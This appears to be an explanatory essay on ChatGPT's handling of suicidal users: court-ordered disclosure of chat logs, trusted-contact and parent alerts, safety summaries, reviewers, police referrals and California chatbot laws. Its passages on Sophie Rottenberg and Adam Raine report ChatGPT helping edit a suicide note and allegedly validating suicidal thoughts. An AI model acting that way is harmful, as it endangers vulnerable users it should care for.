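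She thought that conversations reproducing the publishers' articles could support their claims, and that the others could be relevant to OpenAI's defence of "fair use", which allows some copying without permission, because they showed what else people did with ChatGPT. Data Privacy and Security Insider's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026) explains that she accepted users had a real interest in privacy but thought three safeguards protected it. The sample was a tiny part of the tens of billions of conversations that OpenAI held, OpenAI would de-identify it, and a protective order limited how the parties could use it.

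In a December filing, OpenAI (2025) replied that its process removed names, contact details and identifying numbers but wasn't designed to remove private information such as medical details. The users were not parties to the lawsuit and had no opportunity to object. Techdirt's *Judge Orders OpenAI To Give Lawyers 20 Million Private Chats* (2025) also complained that nobody had asked or notified the users. OpenAI also pointed out that the court had so far let the *Times* withhold its own chat records, which the newspaper considered confidential.

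OpenAI had proposed searching the sample for passages from the publishers' work and handing over only the conversations that matched. It would use classifiers to describe the rest without anyone reading them. The publishers and their expert had estimated that between 0.001% and 0.006% of conversations were relevant to the publishers' works, or 200 to 1,200 of the 20 million.

Judge Stein upheld the order on 5 January 2026. He found that Judge Wang had adequately balanced privacy against relevance, according to MLex's *OpenAI must produce 20m anonymized ChatGPT conversations to news outlets* (2026). Ars Technica's *News orgs win fight to access 20M ChatGPT logs* adds that OpenAI had cited no case law requiring Judge Wang to choose the least burdensome option or explain why she had rejected its search proposal.

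OpenAI's proposal would have exposed far fewer people. But the publishers would have had to rely on OpenAI to search for evidence against itself, and could not have checked what the searches missed. Anyone trying to verify OpenAI's count of suicidal users faces a similar problem.

Restricting access to the records probably protects users more than removing names does. OpenAI's *Reporting the facts about the New York Times' lawsuit* says the company complied with the order under controls designed to stop the *Times* from copying or printing irrelevant conversations. Such controls should make it harder to identify people by running a language model over the records. But a lawyer or expert could still read that Maya wants to die, and she might never find out.

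### Complaints that OpenAI removed too much

After receiving the sample, the publishers complained that OpenAI had removed so much that the conversations were "unusable". In a July 2026 motion for sanctions, the News Plaintiffs (2026) also accused OpenAI of hiding its ability to search its records and of deleting or compressing billions of conversations. Darth Sahara's Russian news report *OpenAI оказалась под угрозой жёстких санкций из-за сокрытия улик* (2026) puts the alleged number of redactions at about 19 billion, an average of 950 per conversation.

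MediaPost's *Publishers Ask Judge To Sanction OpenAI* describes an earlier complaint that OpenAI had blacked out the addresses of the publishers' web pages. A program that removes every web address to protect users could easily do this, and it would also remove evidence of which article a user had asked about. The publishers also alleged that OpenAI had replaced millions of the conversations they had selected, apparently because it had deleted the originals.

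OpenAI denies hiding evidence and accused the publishers of trying to "rewrite history", according to MLex's *OpenAI says news outlets’ sanctions motion seeks to ‘rewrite history’* (2026). In October it used the sample in its own defence. Its expert had found 24 word-for-word reproductions in the 20 million conversations, or about one in 830,000, according to PayAuthors' *OpenAI opposes the news publishers' summary-judgment motion* (2026). The publishers want the court to stop OpenAI from relying on the sample at all. In early November they were still waiting for a ruling on summary judgment, which could settle parts of the case without a trial, according to Rijo's *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (2026).

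### Records kept for one purpose and demanded for another

In March 2026 Judge Wang ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million conversations from before it added a filter to stop ChatGPT from reproducing protected text, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026). *OpenAI must produce millions more ChatGPT conversations in US copyright cases* (Whitford and Rubenfeld, 2026) describes the conversations as anonymous and "recently discovered". The two sides had yet to discuss how to protect users' privacy when OpenAI handed them over.

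The publishers say OpenAI already had two de-identified collections, of about 10 million and 78 million conversations, and had searched them while developing the filter. If they are right, OpenAI's opponents obtained as evidence a collection that OpenAI had used to make its product safer.

A provider that keeps a labelled sample of suicidal conversations to test its detector takes the same risk. The families of users who have died might demand the sample in a lawsuit over the chatbot's safety, or the provider's insurer might demand it in a dispute over who should pay. Either might have good reasons, and a court might impose strict limits, but the people in the sample would have no more say over its disclosure than ChatGPT's users had over the disclosure of their logs.

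Mondaq's *OpenAI Loses Privacy Gambit* observes that the dispute was possible only because OpenAI had kept tens of billions of conversations. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI’s Privacy Bet in Copyright Suit Puts Chatbots on Alert* suggests that the company might have avoided the privacy problem by collecting less data and keeping it for less time. Short retention helps protect old conversations, but it did not protect people who deleted theirs after May 2025, because the judge had suspended deletion. Business customers whose conversations OpenAI never stored were better protected.

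A provider could run its detector during a conversation, add any user it flags as suicidal to a running total, and store neither the text nor the label. A later lawsuit could not expose what Maya had written, unless a court had already ordered the provider to start keeping conversations. But nobody could check whether the detector had been right about her, and the provider would need another way to avoid counting her again in a later conversation.

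## Alerts to relatives and police: ChatGPT's escalation system

OpenAI has to do more to alert Maya's sister than to count Maya. It must know which account is Maya's and whom to contact, and it has someone read the conversation first. This is a fairly new use of ChatGPT's records. Hill and Valentino-DeVries recount that OpenAI's investigators used to look for problems such as fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation material, but did not search conversations for signs of self-harm or distress. OpenAI can now alert a parent or a chosen friend when a user seems suicidal, and the police when a user seems about to harm someone else.

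### How an alert reaches a friend or parent

Since May 2026, adults have been able to choose someone for ChatGPT to alert. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes the steps. Users can name one adult in their settings. If Maya names her sister, her sister receives an invitation that explains the role and has a week to accept it. If she declines, Maya can ask someone else. No alert can go out until both have agreed, whereas Samaritans Radar sought consent only from the person who would receive the alerts.

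On the third evening, when Maya describes a plan, OpenAI's automated monitoring flags the conversation. ChatGPT warns her that it may notify her sister, encourages her to contact her sister herself and suggests ways to start talking. A small team of trained reviewers then reads what she wrote. OpenAI aims to complete this review in under an hour. If the reviewers think the conversation may show a serious safety concern, her sister gets a short message by email, text or app notification.

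According to OpenAI's help page, nobody will review a conversation for this purpose or alert the contact unless ChatGPT has already warned the user. The warning gives Maya a chance to call her sister first, which may be the best result the system can produce. But she could also stop typing, or act on her plan before anyone has read the conversation. An hour is too long for someone who has already taken an overdose. OpenAI presents the feature as an addition to crisis lines and emergency services.

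The message to Maya's sister gives only the general reason, that suicide came up in a potentially concerning way. It asks her to check in and links to advice on how to talk about it, but contains nothing Maya wrote. Leaving out Maya's words spares her some embarrassment, although the message still reveals the fact she may most want to hide. Without them, her sister cannot tell whether Maya has a plan for tonight or had a passing thought this morning. In its advice to contacts, OpenAI acknowledges that an alert may not reflect exactly what someone is going through. It adds that contacts are not solely responsible for the person's safety, and should call emergency services or a helpline if they are worried about immediate danger.

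OpenAI could add one word about urgency, such as "today", to the alert without quoting Maya. Her sister would then know whether to leave work, but a mistaken "today" would cause more alarm than a mistaken request to check in.

OpenAI is also slightly unclear about what can trigger an alert. Its announcement said that talk of self-harm could, but its help pages refer to suicide. Many people who hurt themselves do not intend to die, and they might reasonably want to know which rule applies before they name a contact.

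Consent can also go out of date. Maya can remove her sister at any time, and her sister can leave too, but OpenAI's *Declining or removing yourself as a trusted contact* warns that a request through customer support may take up to a week. Coercion is a more serious problem, and asking for consent in a settings menu does not prevent it. A controlling partner could press someone to name him, and would then learn when she was most vulnerable.

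Alerts to parents began earlier, in autumn 2025, and leave the teenager less choice. A parent who links an account to the teenager's cannot read the conversations, but OpenAI may send the parent an alert if its software and reviewers detect possible signs of acute distress. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) promises that the company will share only what a parent needs to support the teenager's safety. Most parents would want to know, but some teenagers are in distress because of a parent, and an alert could make their situation worse even if it doesn't quote the conversation.

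### Testing the alerts to parents

In August 2026 OpenAI introduced ChatGPT for Teens, a default mode for users under 18, and promoted parent alerts as one of its protections. Common Sense Media, an American group that campaigns for children's online safety, tested it through its Youth AI Safety Institute. The testers explicitly discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm and disordered eating on more than a dozen new accounts linked to a parent's. The institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* reports that none of these conversations produced an alert. The test produced only two alerts across 450 prompts overall, according to Tech Times UK's *ChatGPT's Teen Safety Test Triggered Just Two Parent Alerts Across 450 Prompts* (2026), which adds that OpenAI disputed the findings and defended its process for linking accounts.

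Two alerts from 450 prompts cannot be read as a 0.4% detection rate, because OpenAI does not promise an alert for every worrying message and one conversation can contain many prompts. The result for the new accounts is more informative. If 13 accounts each deserved an alert and none produced one, the true alert rate for such accounts is unlikely to be above about 20%. This assumes that the accounts failed independently, but a single fault in linking new accounts could have blocked every alert even if the detector worked.

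Parents would be no better off in that case, since they can see only whether an alert arrives. In NPR's *ChatGPT for Teens has special safeguards* (2026), Tom Siegel, who led the testing, recommended that teenagers not use the product. The institute was also concerned that parents would put too much trust in safeguards that often fail. A parent who relies on the alerts may take a lack of alerts as good news and ask fewer questions. Because California law includes a duty to alert parents, the failure rate may also matter in court.

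OpenAI could answer this criticism, without identifying any teenager, by publishing figures it already has: how many linked accounts its software flagged, how many of those flags reviewers confirmed, and how long each alert took.

### Safety summaries

A detector that checks one conversation at a time would treat Maya's three evenings as unrelated. OpenAI addresses this with safety summaries, which are short factual notes about earlier signs of risk. A model trained for safety reasoning writes the notes, and ChatGPT uses them in later conversations if they are relevant to a serious safety concern. If Maya says on Monday that she wants to die and on Thursday asks an ordinary-looking question about medicines, ChatGPT can use the note to refuse dangerous details and direct her to help.

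OpenAI describes the notes as a way to improve ChatGPT's replies and does not mention using them to trigger alerts. In tests spanning several conversations, safe replies from GPT-5.5 Instant, then ChatGPT's default model, improved by 39% for suicide and self-harm and by 52% for harm to others. Users showed no meaningful preference between ordinary replies written with and without the notes.

OpenAI also rated the notes in more than 4,000 evaluations. They averaged 4.93 out of 5 for relevance to safety and 4.34 for factual accuracy. The accuracy average is hard to interpret without the spread of scores. If every note scored either 5 or 1, about one in six would have been badly wrong. If none scored below 4, about two thirds would have had a small flaw and the rest none. The first possibility is much worse for users, because a false note can affect later conversations. Someone who wrote a short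 story about an overdose might find ChatGPT unusually cautious a week later without knowing why.

The notes are also a new kind of health record. A note condenses the most sensitive part of what Maya wrote across long conversations into a few lines tied to her account. OpenAI says it keeps the notes only "for a limited time" but has not said how long. Mental health experts advised it on when to create a note and how long ChatGPT should take it into account. A published limit, such as 30 days, would let users and regulators check whether OpenAI kept to it. Letting Maya see and correct her note would also help, although the same access could show a user who was planning to hurt someone how to avoid detection.

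### The people who read flagged conversations

OpenAI has people check flagged conversations because software often misses context and intent. In April 2026, it said reviewers look at the surrounding conversation and at relevant behaviour over time. They have limited access to user information, work in secure systems and must keep what they read confidential.

The Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a "tiny group" that has to search through millions of messages and cannot keep up with the disturbing ones. Sarah, who used to do the work, felt as though she was reading people's diaries for a living.

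A small team of reviewers would fall behind. Chatterjee applies OpenAI's published rate of suicidal planning or intent to 900 million users and calculates that it amounts to more than 1.35 million people a week. If reviewers spent five minutes on each person, they would need 112,500 hours a week, the work of more than 3,200 full-time staff. Trusted Contact needs far fewer reviewers because it applies only to adults who have enrolled. To extend human review to everyone, the company would need either a very large staff or a detector that flags only a small fraction of suicidal users.

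A small shortage of reviewers can also cause reviews to miss a one-hour target. If 20 reviewers could handle 240 conversations an hour but 250 arrived every hour, the wait for a new conversation to be opened would reach one hour after a day and seven hours after a week. An average delay could hide the longest waits, which would occur when many people were in distress at once. The share of reviews finished within an hour, including at night and on holidays, would be a more useful statistic.

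*Inside ‘Project Lily’* (Cox, 2026) used leaked documents to show that people other than safety reviewers also read ChatGPT prompts to help improve OpenAI's models, and that some of these prompts contain sensitive personal information. A user might accept safety review but object to this use. Maya may be glad that a trained reviewer can alert her sister, but she may not want someone to use the same conversation to improve ChatGPT.

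### Tumbler Ridge and the threshold for calling the police

OpenAI's most disputed decision about an alert concerned violence, not suicide. In February 2026, an 18-year-old killed eight people and herself in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. In June 2025, she had described scenarios of gun violence to ChatGPT over several days, and OpenAI's systems had flagged her account. The Decoder's *OpenAI staff debated alerting Canadian police about violent ChatGPT logs*, citing a *Wall Street Journal* report, recounts that about a dozen employees discussed whether to tell the Canadian police, but management decided against it. OpenAI closed the account. It later explained that it had found no evidence of an imminent threat, according to the OECD's *OpenAI Detected Violent Intent in ChatGPT User Before Canadian Mass Shooting* (2026).

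The attack was about eight months away at the time, so OpenAI was literally right that it was not imminent. The weakness of the imminence test is that a conversation may reveal a lot about what someone wants to do but very little about when. Closing the account also meant that OpenAI could no longer see what she wrote there, although the danger had not passed.

The outcome alone does not show that management misjudged the evidence. A fair assessment of the decision would require knowing how many other accounts had contained similar conversations and what became of the people who wrote them. If a hundred users had described similar scenes and 99 were writing fiction, a rule that reported them all would have sent police to 99 people because of their fiction.

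OpenAI's policy has changed in wording and probably in substance. In *Helping people when they need it most* (August 2025), OpenAI said it "may refer" a case to the police if reviewers found an imminent threat of serious physical harm to others. By April 2026, it said it notifies the police when conversations indicate an "imminent and credible" risk of harm to others. The criteria are also more flexible, since users may pose such a risk even if they have not discussed a target, a method or a time. Experts in mental health and behaviour help with difficult cases. OpenAI also tries to stop banned users from opening new accounts.

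The newer policy should catch more people like the Tumbler Ridge attacker, but it will also lead to more reports about people who would never have hurt anyone. OpenAI's April account contains no figures for either group.

Canada's federal privacy law for businesses lets a company disclose personal information without consent, including to the police, in an emergency that threatens someone's life, health or security, but does not require it to do so. Canada's privacy commissioner has called a duty to disclose a separate issue. Such a duty would have to define which threats companies must report. If companies faced penalties only for failing to report, they would tend to report almost everything.

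### Different thresholds for suicide and violence

In August 2025, OpenAI said it was not referring self-harm cases to the police, because of the "uniquely private nature" of ChatGPT conversations. Its April 2026 account mentions the police only in connection with harm to others.

There are good reasons for the difference. A potential victim of an attack has not agreed to the risk, usually does not know about it and cannot take precautions without a warning. Therapists face a similar conflict, and in *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976), California's Supreme Court held that a therapist whose patient poses a serious danger of violence must take reasonable care to protect the intended victim. A suicidal user is both the person at risk and the person whose privacy an alert would invade, so the provider can ask users in advance what they would want.

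But therapists can also break confidentiality to prevent a suicide, so privacy cannot be the whole explanation. A therapist knows the patient and can judge how serious the danger is. OpenAI has only text, from an enormous number of people. If it called the police about just 1% of the 1.35 million users a week, it would make about 700,000 calls a year, roughly 200 times the number of people Facebook's system helped emergency workers reach. Some of those calls would save lives, but others would send armed officers to people who were in no danger, such as someone who had quoted a song.

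A simple model shows how the threshold should vary. Let p be the probability that a flagged person is really in danger, B the good that a justified alert does, and C the harm that a mistaken one does. An alert does more good than harm on average if

p × B > (1 − p) × C, or p > C / (B + C)

If the harm of a mistaken police visit is a quarter of the benefit of a justified one, police should go only when p is above 20%. If the harm of a mistaken message to Maya's sister is a twentieth of the benefit of a justified one, the threshold falls to about 5%. A provider can therefore reasonably rely on much weaker evidence to message a relative the user has chosen than to call the police.

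For violence, B may be far larger because one attacker can kill many people, which is a reason for a lower threshold. But planned attacks are so rare that almost all flags would be false. Suppose that 100 of 900 million users are planning an attack, and that a detector catches 90 of them and wrongly flags one in every 100,000 other users. It would flag about 9,000 innocent people, so only 1% of flags would be correct. Reporting everyone flagged would be worthwhile only if a justified report did over 100 times as much good as a mistaken one did harm. Human reviewers can considerably increase the share of reports that are correct by dismissing fiction and jokes, which is a strong reason to have them despite the loss of privacy.

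The model leaves out how people change their behaviour once they know about the alerts. If a threshold makes suicidal users stop writing honestly, there will be fewer true cases to find.

### Whether people would stop confiding

The death of Sophie Rottenberg, the 29-year-old woman mentioned at the start, is relevant to both sides of this objection. She had worked as a public health policy analyst in Washington and was looking for a new job in autumn 2024, when her parents noticed she was anxious and sleeping badly. For months she confided in ChatGPT, which acted as a therapist called Harry. She died in early February 2025. Her parents learned of the conversations months later, when her best friend looked through her laptop and found a log of nearly 1,800 pages.

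ChatGPT had recommended 988, the American crisis line, to the daughter of the journalist Laura Reiley, but it is unclear whether she ever contacted it. ChatGPT also helped edit her suicide note, according to Giacomazzo in *Sam Altman Blasted by Grieving Mother Over ChatGPT's Role*. Reiley believes that the chatbot kept her daughter from opening up to other people.

Rottenberg may have confided in ChatGPT because nobody else would find out. The psychologist Vaile Wright told Chatterjee that many people fear burdening others, and that a chatbot appeals to them because it is always available and doesn't judge. If Rottenberg had expected an alert to reach her parents, she might not have told ChatGPT either. But confiding in it did not bring her help from a person. The privacy of such conversations is worth protecting if they relieve distress or lead people towards care, but it is worth less if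 they replace talking to someone who could help.

Trusted Contact might not have helped Rottenberg, because she would have had to choose someone in advance and she was hiding how bad things were from everyone close to her. People like her may be the least likely to enrol. OpenAI could have alerted her relatives without her consent only if it had known who they were. If it hadn't, its main alternative would have been to contact the police.

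There is little direct evidence on how alerts affect what people tell a chatbot. In a 2025 USENIX Security paper, Kwesi, Cao and colleagues interviewed 21 Americans about using general-purpose chatbots for their mental health. Participants wrongly believed that the law protected these conversations as it does sessions with a licensed therapist. They also tended to worry less about emotional disclosures than about financial details or their location. The sample is too small to show how common such beliefs are, but the interviews suggest that some people confide in chatbots because they misunderstand the law.

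The studies of HIV testing had the same difficulty, because most people did not know about named reporting, and fewer said they would take a test when interviewers described the policy. If alerts discouraged even one in ten of ChatGPT's 1.35 million suicidal users, 135,000 people a week would keep quiet. A provider should not try to avoid that by not telling users about the alerts. Some would eventually find out when a relative received a frightening message, and others would read about the alerts in the news.

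Trusted Contact is voluntary, which answers much of the objection for adults. Maya can talk about suicide without anyone telling her sister, as long as she never names her sister as her trusted contact. OpenAI has to make this clear, because users who wrongly believe that every dark remark leads to an alert will be as guarded as if it were true. The objection is stronger for teenagers with linked accounts. They did not choose who would receive the alert, and they could avoid it by switching to a chatbot with fewer safeguards.

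### Whether alerts save lives

No known study shows that alerts from a chatbot prevent deaths. OpenAI published no results when it launched Trusted Contact, relying instead on clinicians' advice and on research that links social connection to a lower risk of suicide. Arthur Evans, chief executive of the American Psychological Association, made the same argument in support of the feature. But people with close friends may be at lower risk for many reasons, so this research does not show that a brief message to one friend lowers the risk.

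The closest evidence comes from a more demanding programme. King and colleagues (2019) followed up a trial of 448 teenagers who had been in a psychiatric hospital because of suicidal thoughts or behaviour. Half nominated adults to support them, and the researchers trained those adults and telephoned them every week for three months. Eleven to 14 years later, two people in that group had died of any cause, compared with 13 in the group that received only usual care. The result is encouraging but is based on 15 deaths, and the original trial found little effect on suicidal thoughts. Trusted Contact offers the friend a link to advice rather than training and weekly calls.

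The suicide prevention researcher Holly Wilcox told Chatterjee that someone who intends to die needs to reach a person trained to assess the risk and get them into care. By that standard, a message to Maya's sister helps mainly if the sister knows what to do next. A provider could test this by randomly assigning enrolled users' contacts to receive either the current message alone or a message followed by a call from a trained counsellor.

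Such a trial would have to be large. If 0.5% of flagged users died by suicide within a year (an invented figure), researchers would need about 70,000 people in each group to have a good chance of detecting a one-fifth reduction in deaths. Few health services could recruit that many suicidal people, but a trial in ChatGPT might reach that number if enough users enrol. Researchers would also have to match accounts to death records under people's real names to find out who had died.

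In October 2026 Reiley made a more modest request, urging OpenAI to let researchers study the conversations of users who have died. OpenAI replied that it was continuing to strengthen its safeguards with clinicians, while its chief executive, Sam Altman, acknowledged that experts were still unsure how best to handle these crises. England's inquiry into patient suicides has done similar research with clinical records for decades, and could be a model for approval and oversight. Studying the conversations of users who died could show how often ChatGPT had flagged them, what it had said in reply, and whether anyone had time to act. It would not show how well any warning sign predicts suicide, because many survivors may have written the same things.

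## American state laws on detecting suicidal users and reporting the numbers

OpenAI published its estimates and built its alerts voluntarily, and it could stop publishing the estimates or sending the alerts. American states have begun to require some of these measures by law. By September 2026, twelve states had passed laws on "companion chatbots", all of which require providers to detect suicidal users and refer them to help. California has since passed a second law, and it considered a third that would have stopped some conversations until a person had read them.

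### What SB 243 requires

Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 243 in October 2025. The final text, the California Legislature's *Companion chatbots* (2025), covers AI systems that give human-like replies, can meet a user's social needs and can sustain a relationship over many conversations. It exempts bots that only do jobs such as customer service, and some video game characters and smart speakers. It doesn't name ChatGPT or Gemini, but the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection argued in *Companion chatbots* (2025), its analysis of an earlier draft, that general-purpose chatbots belonged in the definition because people form intense attachments to them too.

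The law bars a provider, which it calls an "operator", from letting a companion chatbot talk to users unless the operator has a protocol for preventing the chatbot from producing content about suicide or self-harm. Under the protocol, if a user writes that they want to die, the operator must show them a notice referring them to a crisis service, such as a hotline. The operator must also publish details of the protocol on its website. The law does not require anyone to read the user's conversation or contact their family.

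From 1 July 2027, each operator must report annually to the Office of Suicide Prevention, part of the state's public health department. The report must give the number of referral notices the operator issued in the previous calendar year and describe its protocols for responding to suicidal users and for controlling what the chatbot says about suicide. It must not contain identifiers or personal information about users. The office posts the data online.

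The same clause also excludes information that would not identify anyone. The report may include "only the information listed" in the law, and the list omits the number of users and the detector's error rates. An operator could perhaps include the error rates in the description of its protocols, or publish them elsewhere.

### How the count changed

The July 2025 draft would have required operators to report how often they detected suicidal thoughts in users and how often the chatbot itself brought up suicide. Independent auditors would have checked compliance, and the public would have seen a summary of their findings.

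TechNet, a technology trade group, and its allies objected that the reports and audits would be costly for general-purpose models without making users much safer. The committee replied that large companies already detected suicidal users and so probably counted them too, and that audits would keep companies from "grading their own homework". The legislature still removed the audits, according to the Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *Companion chatbots* (2025), and the final law requires companies to count only referral notices.

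The count of times the chatbot raised the subject of suicide may be the bigger loss, because it would have measured the product's behaviour. A sudden rise in that count would have pointed to a fault in the chatbot, whereas a rise in the number of suicidal users could have many causes. Operators must now describe their safeguards against the chatbot raising the subject, but they need not report how often those safeguards fail.

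The number of detections can also differ from the number of referrals. If an operator detected 10,000 suicidal conversations but a software fault stopped 4,000 of the referral notices, it would have reported 10,000 under the draft but would report 6,000 under the law, and readers would need both numbers to notice the fault.

The California State Association of Psychiatrists supported the bill partly because data on suicidal thoughts among minors would help policymakers understand how chatbots affect young people. The final law will not produce those data because it does not require counts of suicidal thoughts or separate figures for minors.

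### What a count of referrals can show

Suppose two fictional operators, Alder and Birch, each report 9,000 referral notices for the same year. For simplicity, assume each notice went to a different user and none was a false alarm.

| | Alder | Birch |
|---|---|---|
| Users | 1 million | 5 million |
| Users who express suicidal thoughts | 10,000 | 50,000 |
| Share of them that the detector catches | 90% | 18% |
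| Suicidal users who get no referral | 1,000 | 41,000 |
| Referral notices reported | 9,000 | 9,000 |

Suicidal thoughts are equally common among both companies' users, but Birch misses most of them. California will publish only the last row, in which the two companies look identical. Adding the number of users would make the comparison worse, because Alder would have nine notices per 1,000 users and Birch fewer than two, so Birch would look about five times safer. A reader who also knew the detectors' sensitivity could work out the true rates by first dividing the 9,000 notices by 0.9 for Alder and by 0.18 for Birch. With real detectors, the reader would also need the specificity, as with OpenAI's estimates.

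Even a perfect count of suicidal users would not show which chatbot was safer. One chatbot might encourage a user's despair before showing a hotline number, while another might calm the user and then show the same number, and each case would count as one notice. One chatbot may also have a higher count because people who are already suicidal prefer it.

The law leaves operators some choice about how to count. They report the number of notices rather than people, so Maya's three evenings could add three to the total, or dozens if the notice reappeared after every message. The law also does not specify whether to include users outside California. An operator that wanted a smaller number could show one notice per conversation, which would do little harm, or make its detector less sensitive, which would leave people in danger without a referral. Journalists who treat a low count as good news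 would encourage operators to make their detectors less sensitive.

The counts still have some uses. If an operator's total fell from 80,000 to 8,000 while its audience stayed the same, the state would have good reason to ask whether the detector had broken. An operator that used one detector nationwide could also report the count and number of users in each state. Health officials could then compare states more reliably than they could compare products, because the detector's errors would be roughly the same in every state.

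Probably no one in California will check the figures. The health department told legislators that it could collect and publish them with its existing staff. People can sue for at least $1,000 per violation, but only if the violation injured them. Someone who should have received a referral might be able to show injury, but it is hard to see how anyone could show that a misleading total had injured them.

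### The demand for "evidence-based methods"

SB 243 also requires operators to use "evidence-based methods for measuring suicidal ideation", but it does not define these methods or require operators to report the measurements.

Hanson, writing for the think tank Future of Privacy Forum, considers this a serious problem and knows of no method that can accurately predict at scale, outside a clinic, whether someone intends to harm themselves. Language models recognise explicit statements fairly well but are inconsistent with vaguer ones. In one test, a user mentioned wondering about death without thinking about how or when. The chatbot treated this as a philosophical question and offered no crisis resources. Operators that miss such remarks will also report inaccurate numbers.

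The objection is right about vague remarks but overstates the problem of prediction. The law requires operators to measure suicidal thoughts, not to predict who will attempt suicide. Measuring what people have written is easier than predicting what they will do, and a regulator could reasonably interpret "evidence-based" as requiring operators to test their detectors against clinician-labelled conversations. Until a regulator does so, an operator could claim to comply because its keyword list once appeared in a published study.

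### Adam's Law

Newsom signed SB 1119, known as Adam's Law, on 10 September 2026, along with 12 other bills to protect children online, according to CalMatters. It is named after Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who died by suicide in April 2025. His parents allege that ChatGPT validated his suicidal thoughts and discouraged him from seeking his family's help. In a statement from Senator Padilla's office, they called the law "a serious and much needed step forward".

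The final text, in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), applies to users under 18, and its main duties begin on 1 July 2027. If an operator determines that there is a "credible and imminent threat" of suicide or self-harm by a child, it must take at least one of two steps:

- alert a parent whose account is linked to the child's as soon as practicable, unless this risks serious harm to the child, and tell the child about the alert
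- give the child a quick way to connect directly to 988 or another crisis line

An operator can therefore comply without alerting a parent. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Companion chatbots* (2026), the stricter June version required operators to alert a linked parent within 12 hours if there was a substantial risk of any harm the bill covered. The final version better protects a teenager whose distress comes from a violent father, but a teenager whose parents would have come home to help may get only a button for calling a helpline.

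Adam's Law also requires operators to keep some conversations for at least three years. The duty begins when an operator alerts a parent, or learns that a child has died or seriously self-harmed because of the conversations, and it covers any that indicate serious self-harm or a risk of it. If the operator has not yet told a parent, it must do so where practicable. The rule stops a company from deleting evidence that a family may need, but it also creates an archive of very sensitive conversations that a court could later order the company to hand over. Offering a helpline does not by itself trigger the duty, so an operator that wants to hold less evidence has a reason to offer a helpline instead of alerting a parent.

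Other provisions bar operators from selling children's personal information from the chatbot, or using it beyond what is necessary to provide the service, protect safety and security, obey the law or defend legal claims. Operators also may not use personal information from a child's chats to target advertising, although they can show advertisements related to products the child expresses interest in during the session.

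By default, the chatbot may not use a child's earlier conversations in later ones, but the law exempts information necessary for the child's safety, so OpenAI could probably keep using its safety summaries for teenagers. The law does not limit how long an operator may keep such summaries.

An existing chatbot needs its first independent child safety audit by 1 January 2029 and another every two years. Auditors must describe how the operator tested its safeguards, which might reveal that a detector rarely works, but they do not have to measure the detector's sensitivity themselves. The public will see only a high-level summary. The attorney general can obtain the full report for cause but must keep it confidential. The June version of the bill would have let approved researchers study anonymised, aggregated audit data, but the final law does not.

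Companies with annual revenue below $500 million need no audit before 2032. This exemption partly addresses the American Innovators Network's complaint that the bill would impose disproportionate costs on startups, but it may also cover many smaller apps designed for companionship. A coalition led by the California Chamber of Commerce had called the bill's duties overly prescriptive, while some child safety groups wanted stronger ones. McQue (2026) reports in *Google is helping write AI chatbot safety laws* that technology companies have been trying to shape state rules to exempt some of their key products.

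### The proposal to pause conversations

Assembly Member Gail Pellerin introduced AB 1988 in February 2026. The original version would have required a chatbot to encourage the user to seek human help if it detected a credible statement of intent to harm oneself or others. If the user repeated or escalated the statement, the chatbot would have had to stop replying for 20 minutes.

Pellerin amended the bill in April. Under the new version, described in GovBuddy's *AB 1988* (2026), a second such statement within 72 hours would stop the chatbot until an employee or agent of the operator had read the statements in context and decided what to do. Depending on the operator's policy, the reviewer could restart the conversation, close the account or notify someone. If Maya's second and third evenings were two days apart, the chatbot would warn her on the second evening and stop on the third.

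The sponsor, Didi Hirsch Mental Health Services, argued that human intervention can reduce the risk of harm within minutes, according to the Assembly committee's April analysis, *Companion chatbots* (2026). The bill's findings also cited crisis counselling research as evidence that pauses can reduce impulsivity. But a pause brings human intervention only if the user contacts someone or the reviewer acts quickly. The amended bill set no deadline for the review and did not require reviewers to have clinical training. If a small company had nobody working between 11 p.m. and 7 a.m., Maya could lose the one thing she was talking to for eight hours, whereas the original pause, though arbitrary in length, ended after 20 minutes.

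The warning might also lead people to avoid the subject of suicide or switch to another chatbot, because they would know that a second mention would end the conversation.

AB 1988 would have improved the statistics, though. From 2028, operators would have reported every credible statement they detected, how long each pause lasted and what they did in response. This would have restored something like the count that SB 243 lost. The reports could not contain personal information, but a list of individual pauses is a greater privacy risk than a total. If a small app reported only one pause that led to a call to the police, people who knew about the call might recognise the user.

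Two Assembly committees passed the bill 14–0 and 16–0, according to the Assembly Committee on Appropriations' *AB 1988* (2026). *Companion Chatbots* (2026), an analysis for the California State Board of Behavioral Sciences, which licenses therapists, recommended supporting it. A cable industry group objected that the bill defined companion chatbots too broadly and preferred New York's definition. The bill passed the Assembly, but Pellerin cancelled three Senate committee hearings in June, the last listed as final. GovBuddy showed no further action in early July, and the session ended on 31 August, so the bill appears to have died without a Senate vote.

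### The laws of twelve states compared

*What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) compared the laws shortly before Newsom signed Adam's Law. The table combines the paper's findings with Hanson's and with the text of SB 243.

| Requirement | States |
|---|---|
| Detect suicidal users and refer them to help | All twelve: California, Hawaii and New York (in force); Colorado, Connecticut, Georgia, Idaho, Iowa, Nebraska, Oregon, Rhode Island and Washington (from 2027) |
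| Escalate repeated or severe cases | Colorado, Georgia, Oregon |
| Use "evidence-based methods" | California, Hawaii |
| Use "clinical best practices and expertise" | Connecticut, Oregon |
| Report on referrals | Most of these laws, usually as totals sent to a state agency or published online |

Oregon has the strongest escalation requirement. If a user continues to express suicidal thoughts after receiving crisis resources, the chatbot must provide "additional intervention" based on clinical practice. That requirement could apply to Maya on her third evening, when repeating a hotline number might not be enough. According to Hanson, none of the laws sets a specific threshold for ending a conversation.

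Several laws also cover other harms, such as eating disorders or violence, so one state's total may include referrals that another's leaves out. Adding the states' figures would not give a national rate of suicidal talk.

### The conflict with health privacy law

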